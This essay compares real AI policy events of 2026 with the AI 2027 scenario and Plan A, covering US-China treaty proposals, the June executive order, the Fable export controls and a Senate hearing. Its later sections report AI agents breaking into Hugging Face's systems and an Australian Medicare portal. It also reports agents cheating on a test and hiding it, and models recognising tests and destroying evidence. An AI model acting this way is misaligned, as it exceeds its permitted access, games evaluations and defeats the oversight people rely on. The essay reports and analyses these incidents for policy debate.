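Buterin thinks the least intrusive reliable way to slow dangerous AI is probably a treaty on the most advanced hardware. Many of the technologies that would secure computers against attack could also help verify such a treaty. He expects armed forces and their contractors to push for an exemption, and warns that military-only AI progress might make things worse. Kokotajlo also wants international coordination, and likened the resulting authority to the UN Security Council. Noah Weinberger, an undergraduate with a background in political science, found the comparison discouraging because any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution. His objection is a good one for a treaty that goes through the Council, but the United States and China could sign a treaty outside it.

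Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is the authors' own answer. *AI 2040*, the post that launched it (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), describes the plan as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", although the effects that follow from it are meant as predictions. Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. According to *AI 2040*, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030, when it would have arrived without their intervention, to 2040.

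Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). It has to work even if each government expects the other to cheat:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies can design or make them, all of them in the United States, China or places that depend on one of the two. Inspectors make sure that chips go only to licensed customers.
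2. They find the existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. The project estimates that this would locate 98.5% of them.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side can send auditors and install equipment that monitors what the other's computers are doing.

Companies keep developing AI at these sites, under a limit on its abilities that both governments raise together. All AI research is public. In the mid-2030s they pause at AIs about as capable as the greatest human geniuses and use them to work on alignment. Other countries receive access to the AIs and a share of the wealth, but little voting power. Around 2040, if everyone is very confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while people still decide ordinary policy.

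The case for expecting China to consent is that its leaders would share many American worries about the speed of AI and the disruption it causes, and that China is behind, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. This is reasonable, but America's lead also gives Washington a reason to refuse, and in *AI 2027* the White House turns China down precisely because America is ahead. Plan A avoids this problem by assumption. Alexander says that America makes only good choices in the story, while every other country behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when it has a reason to. The plan is useful for showing how a deal might work if an American president wanted one, but it leaves open whether a president would.

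Plan A also needs political will at home for more than ten years. Alexander says this comes from trustworthy AI advisers, which help voters and politicians see where each policy leads. In *AI 2027*, officials lose control by relying on AI advice, so the plan depends on the monitoring and safety research working first.

Cheating is another risk. Of every million Chinese chips, 15,000 could stay hidden, and the project calculates that a secret programme of that relative size would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. Progress in chips and algorithms would eventually make it possible to train a dangerous AI on hardware too modest to track. The deal might also collapse for ordinary political reasons. Alexander points to New START, the nuclear arms treaty that Russia suspended in 2023 and that expired in 2026, and to the Iran nuclear agreement, which by his count barely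 lasted two years. The plan also confines AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all the parties monitor, because differences in growth rates compound. If AI let the American economy grow by 150% a year and China's by only 100%, America's would pull ahead by a factor of (2.5 ÷ 2)¹⁰, or about nine, in ten years.

In a comment on Kokotajlo and colleagues' post, a reader, Csaba Tóth, raised a more political objection. The plan assumes that by 2028 American leaders will see AI as a race to superintelligence that they can manage only with China. Tóth argued that most politicians treat AI and China as separate issues and find superintelligence absurd. If they did come to believe in it, he doubted that they would leave it to private companies, because the public dislikes those companies, candidates would compete to offer the simplest solution, and the Defense Production Act might provide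 the legal means for a takeover. This is a serious problem for Plan A, in which private companies keep building AI, because the alarm that makes a deal possible also makes nationalisation attractive. Nationalisation would not necessarily prevent a deal, however, since the two governments could also inspect state-owned data centres.

In November 2026, Kokotajlo again defended slowing down AI in a discussion with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, hosted by Patel (2026) and titled *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Patel had expected a debate but found that they agreed on a lot. Both thought the world needs a plan that makes sense, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty may be necessary. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, and Patel's subtitle for the episode suggests why: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at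 stake." Kokotajlo believes people will probably lose control of AI within a couple of years unless someone substantially slows the companies down.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about timing. Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Kokotajlo also thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, but the deal in Plan A does not come until 2029. The AI Futures Project says it chose the dates to make the story concrete and would like to see something similar soon. In July 2026, however, Alexander estimated that the monitoring equipment was one or two years away, so on Kokotajlo's forecast the two governments might have to sign before they could check on each other.

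## How have governments acted since, compared with the scenario?

In *AI 2027*, the US government does little about AI before the end of 2026 except hire OpenBrain for defence work. The briefings, the theft and the votes all come in 2027, so real events up to December 2026 can test only the story's early picture of whom officials listen to, what alarms them and how much the race with China influences them. But by June 2026, the real government had already intervened more forcefully than the fictional one does when first briefed on Agent-2, in February 2027.

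### The race delays an order

Donald Trump began his second term by cutting AI oversight. An order in January 2025 told officials to end the previous administration's measures on advanced AI, and an action plan that July described a "race to achieve global dominance" (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). But by the spring of 2026 the White House had drafted an order that would let federal agencies examine the most capable models before release. It invited AI executives to a signing in late May, then abruptly postponed it (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump told reporters that America was ahead of China and that he feared the order would slow it down, saying it "could have been a blocker" (JBizNews, *Trump Pulls AI Oversight Order at the Last Minute*).

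This closely matches the scenario, in which the President also refuses to give up a lead. But the fictional President turns down a pause or a treaty, while Trump balked at a review that would have been voluntary for companies. The resemblance ended on June 2, when Trump signed a nearly identical order. The race delayed the measure and may have weakened it, but didn't prevent it.

The text of Executive Order 14409, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives agencies these tasks:

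- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which AIs count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber capabilities.
- Within 60 days, agencies design a voluntary framework. Developers who take part can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help to choose those partners.
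- The Treasury sets up a clearinghouse, also voluntary for industry, to find software flaws and coordinate repairs.

The order requires nothing of AI companies and says that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days of access, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

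Klare reads the order as part of a more cautious stance, which is fair compared with January 2025. But the order's threshold measures only hacking ability, so a model that deceived its developers but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The access period also depends on a planned release, so the framework, like Britain's agreement with OpenBrain in *AI 2027*, sets no period for examining a model that a company keeps for its own research.

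### What the companies tell officials

The fictional President takes advice from technology executives, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist, advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency. JBizNews describes Sacks as the leader of the administration's business-aligned wing and the postponement as a victory for that wing. This matches the scenario well, but the scenario leaves out another source of opposition that the article mentions. Some of Trump's supporters distrust large technology companies, and they argued that even a voluntary framework would become rules that favour the biggest firms.

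OpenAI asked for more regulation than Trump ordered. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the day he signed the order, proposes a federal law requiring yearly independent audits, whistleblower protection and testing of the most capable models before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, would run the tests. It could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The law would also override state laws on the same risks.

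In the scenario, the companies that ask for regulation are falling behind and want it to slow OpenBrain. OpenAI's position is different because it is one of the leaders, though a leading developer can accept a law that leaves every release decision to developers. The proposal also calls for regular outside assessments of powerful models that companies use internally, and says policymakers have no reliable way to measure how far AI is speeding up its own development. Officials in *AI 2027* have the same problem in the summer of 2027.

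Officials also depended on the companies for news of weaknesses in cryptography. OpenAI and Anthropic told the government about flaws they had found, and in early December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings, but they announced no pause, and it is not yet clear whether a request is enough to secure one. The government's reliance on the companies for information fits the scenario, but the request does not, because no official in the story asks OpenBrain to stop a line of research before the crisis over Agent-4.

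### No company has OpenBrain's place

In the scenario, OpenBrain has one big defence contract and the President's support. In July 2025 the Pentagon instead awarded AI contracts to four rival companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI), according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. Military use also came earlier than in the scenario, where the Pentagon starts expanding its work with OpenBrain only in late 2026 and bureaucracy slows integration. The same eWeek timeline reports that special forces used Anthropic's model Claude in the January 2026 raid to capture Nicolás Maduro.

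During contract talks in February 2026, Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude to run autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth answered that only the Pentagon could set such rules and declared the company a "supply chain risk", which, Klare explains, essentially barred it from federal contracts. A presidential memorandum of June 6 bans unlawful surveillance with AI but also lets the government end contracts with suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with administration policy.

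*AI 2027* treats the defence contract as the government's main means of making a company more careful, first about spies and later about misalignment. In its first serious contract dispute with an AI company, the real government used the same kind of leverage to get rid of the company's restrictions. That difference matters more than which company is in favour, because the scenario's slowdown depends on how officials use their power over OpenBrain.

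Courts have acted against the executive branch faster than AI 2027 allows, though some have deferred to it. A footnote in the scenario calls courts too slow or too deferential to restrain the executive. In March, Judge Rita Lin blocked a ban on federal use of Claude that Trump had announced the month before, calling it "First Amendment retaliation". In April an appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon. Later rulings were also split, according to a November summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A California court found in August that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation, but in September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law.

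The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, added to the pressure in the autumn. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and Axios reported later that month that it was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. In the scenario, by contrast, OpenBrain is protected when its rivals ask for regulation in July 2027. A single company could still win over the President next year, but at the end of 2026 this part of the scenario does not match what has happened.

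### Did *AI 2027* predict the fight over Fable?

AI's hacking ability was the first thing to alarm the government, as the scenario predicted. Early in 2026 Anthropic limited its model Claude Mythos to selected users because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Klare lists Mythos among the reasons the administration rethought its approach. At least for this model, the scenario overestimated secrecy. In the scenario, OpenBrain also withholds Agent-2, but it tells only a few dozen officials what the model can do, while Anthropic announced Mythos's capabilities and shared the model with outside organisations that wanted to fix their own systems.

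On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more safeguards, to the public. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes what followed. On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gave officials a report on how its researchers had bypassed some of the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials. Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. they gave it 90 minutes to take down both Fable and Mythos, without explaining the threat, according to a source at the company. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter imposing export controls.

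Kahn (2026) reported for Fortune that the controls covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States. This group included many of Anthropic's employees, so the company cut off all users by about ten that night.

The two sides still disagree about whether this was justified. Anthropic argued that the technique was simple and worked on other models too, and a source close to the company said it had told the government about the release several times without hearing an objection. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, thought the response was disproportionate because the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders need to ask. An official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed the company's handling of the problem. The Washington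 Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) gives another trigger, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. If that is right, the episode looks more like the theft in the scenario's February 2027, although gaining access to a model is much less serious than stealing its weights.

The government lifted the controls on June 30. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic offered early access to future models for federal testers, research teams dedicated to the government's concerns, and a common scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, for rating the severity of bypasses of a model's safeguards.

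In a July post on Plan A at Astral Codex Ten, Alexander credited *AI 2027* with predicting "something like the fight over Fable". His evidence, in a footnote, is a passage from *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, which he published in April 2025. The passage says that if AI masters cyberwarfare, governments will come under intense pressure to step in, and that AI companies will probably not be fully nationalised but will end up "in the same bucket as uranium miners".

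The passage holds up well. Hacking was the trigger, and the government did step in, using export controls, which is roughly how a state treats companies that handle sensitive materials. But the post it comes from says that the opinions are Alexander's own and that the rest of the team may not share them. The team as a whole can take credit only for a vaguer prediction. *Introducing AI 2027* summarises the forecast as the US government taking notice of AI in early 2027, perhaps because of cyberwarfare, and drawing AI companies into a relationship like that of defence contractors. The real intervention came at least half a year earlier than that.

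*AI 2027* contains no such fight. Its officials see a hacking AI mainly as an advantage to protect from China, and they work with the company that owns it. In July 2027 they let the company release Agent-3-mini despite the evidence about biological weapons. The real government forced a company to withdraw a public product within days, over a much smaller danger. Alexander correctly foresaw the cause of the fight, but the scenario predicted nearly the opposite of how the government responded to a risky release.

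The episode also changes what the June 2 order means in practice. The order disclaims mandatory licensing, but ten days after Trump signed it, an official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration. Another person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime". Because it rests on threats and improvised controls instead of a statute, it is fast, like OpenBrain's contract, and similarly dependent on what the officials in office at the time worry about.

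### Allies find out late

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about it only in September, according to a November report in Information Age. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

In *AI 2027*, Australia is one of four close intelligence allies that get limited access to Agent-3 in August 2027, after months of not knowing what American AIs can do. The real delay was about as long, but it concerned an accident that had already affected Australia. The Fable controls are a closer parallel. For more than two weeks, the US government barred its allies, along with everyone else abroad, from a model that their citizens had been using days before. *AI 2027* predicted that allies would have to wait for access to a secret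 model, but not that they would lose access to a public one.

### China has not visibly centralised

In the scenario, China begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. A collective led by DeepCent is soon using almost half of the country's AI computing power.

In late 2026, Chinese AI companies didn't appear to be merging as they do in the scenario. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, was still releasing models under its own name, and in December it published code for running them on Huawei chips. A report by two Republican House committee chairs, which The Record covered in November, describes American companies adopting Chinese models because anyone can download and modify them. A state could conceivably merge its laboratories in secret while they kept publishing, so outsiders can't rule out an early stage of centralisation. Even in the scenario, the merger isn't complete until about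 mid-2027.

Computing power is easier to compare, provided the measures match. *AI 2027* gives China about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026. In November, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Horinger is one of the largest data centres in China, and Colossus 2 is the largest in the world. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first is a national share of the world total and the second compares two data centres.

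The right counterpart to Horinger is the scenario's data centre at Tianwan. The scenario's summary gives that site 10% of the world's AI computing power in 2026, about as much as a top American company. The main text is less generous. In August 2027 it gives China 10% of the total, with a little over half of that at Tianwan, against 20% for OpenBrain:

0.5 × 10% = 5%, and 5% ÷ 20% = 1/4

On the lower figure, the scenario's main Chinese site therefore has at least a quarter of the computing power of the leading American company. Horinger has about a fourteenth of the capacity of a single American site. China might have a larger site that Epoch did not examine, and it still has time to expand before August 2027, but so far the scenario has overestimated how much hardware China would gather in one place. Being this far behind would give China more reason to want a deal and Washington less reason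 to offer one.

### Kokotajlo before the Senate

Congress also acted earlier than in *AI 2027*, where it begins to investigate in October 2027, after the leak about Agent-4. On September 30, 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue" AI agents, with Kokotajlo among the witnesses. The hearing was a response to an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

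Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, described the scale of the attack (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a test of their cyber skills. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in the attack. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it.

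Kokotajlo used the incident to make a larger argument to the senators, which he published in full as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026). He said that Anthropic and OpenAI are racing towards superintelligence by trying to automate AI research. He gave them about a 50% chance of succeeding by the end of 2028, the same as he had that summer. Swarms of agents would then be hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face, which is the scale of *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3. Humans would be like the board of a company made up entirely of AIs, relying on the AIs to explain what was going on.

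He warned that the same kind of misbehaviour might go unnoticed in a year or two. AIs increasingly know when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test will soon be almost no evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. Their written reasoning, which researchers have used to follow their thinking, is becoming less informative, and they are getting good enough at hacking to destroy the evidence. He added that the agents in the July incident had apparently received some alignment training and scored reasonably well on alignment tests.

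He asked for two things. The first was much more transparency. He said there had been several rogue swarms, including at least one that seriously compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, yet METR could investigate only one incident and had six days on the premises. Officials in the scenario have the same problem, as they must take a company's word for its safety. The hearing itself was an example, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify, according to the chairman, Josh Hawley.

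Kokotajlo's other request was to move computing power away from automating AI research. Recent estimates suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for AI research and development. He proposed cutting that share to, for example, 10%, and using the rest for safety research, useful products and lower prices. This would initially cut the computing power used for research to a fifth of its current amount, but that amount would grow with the company's total. If the total doubled every year, 10% of it would match the amount used for research today in a little over two years. But Kokotajlo also offered a test that doesn't depend on the share: if companies really slowed down, their measured progress towards automated research would slow too. He said the government should intervene because the companies' leaders had agreed that they needed to pace themselves but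 had not yet meaningfully done so.

The senators' replies were divided. Joni Ernst, a Republican, made the argument that prevails in the scenario: "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gary Peters, a Democrat, felt caught between the two dangers. Ruben Gallego, also a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let rogue agents run loose in its economy, a point no one in *AI 2027*'s White House makes. Hawley, a Republican, wanted companies to pay for the damage their agents cause, which put him at odds with much of his party and with the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Liability would give companies a reason to prevent the next break-in, but it would do little about the danger Kokotajlo described, that the AIs will hide the damage until it is too late to sue anyone.
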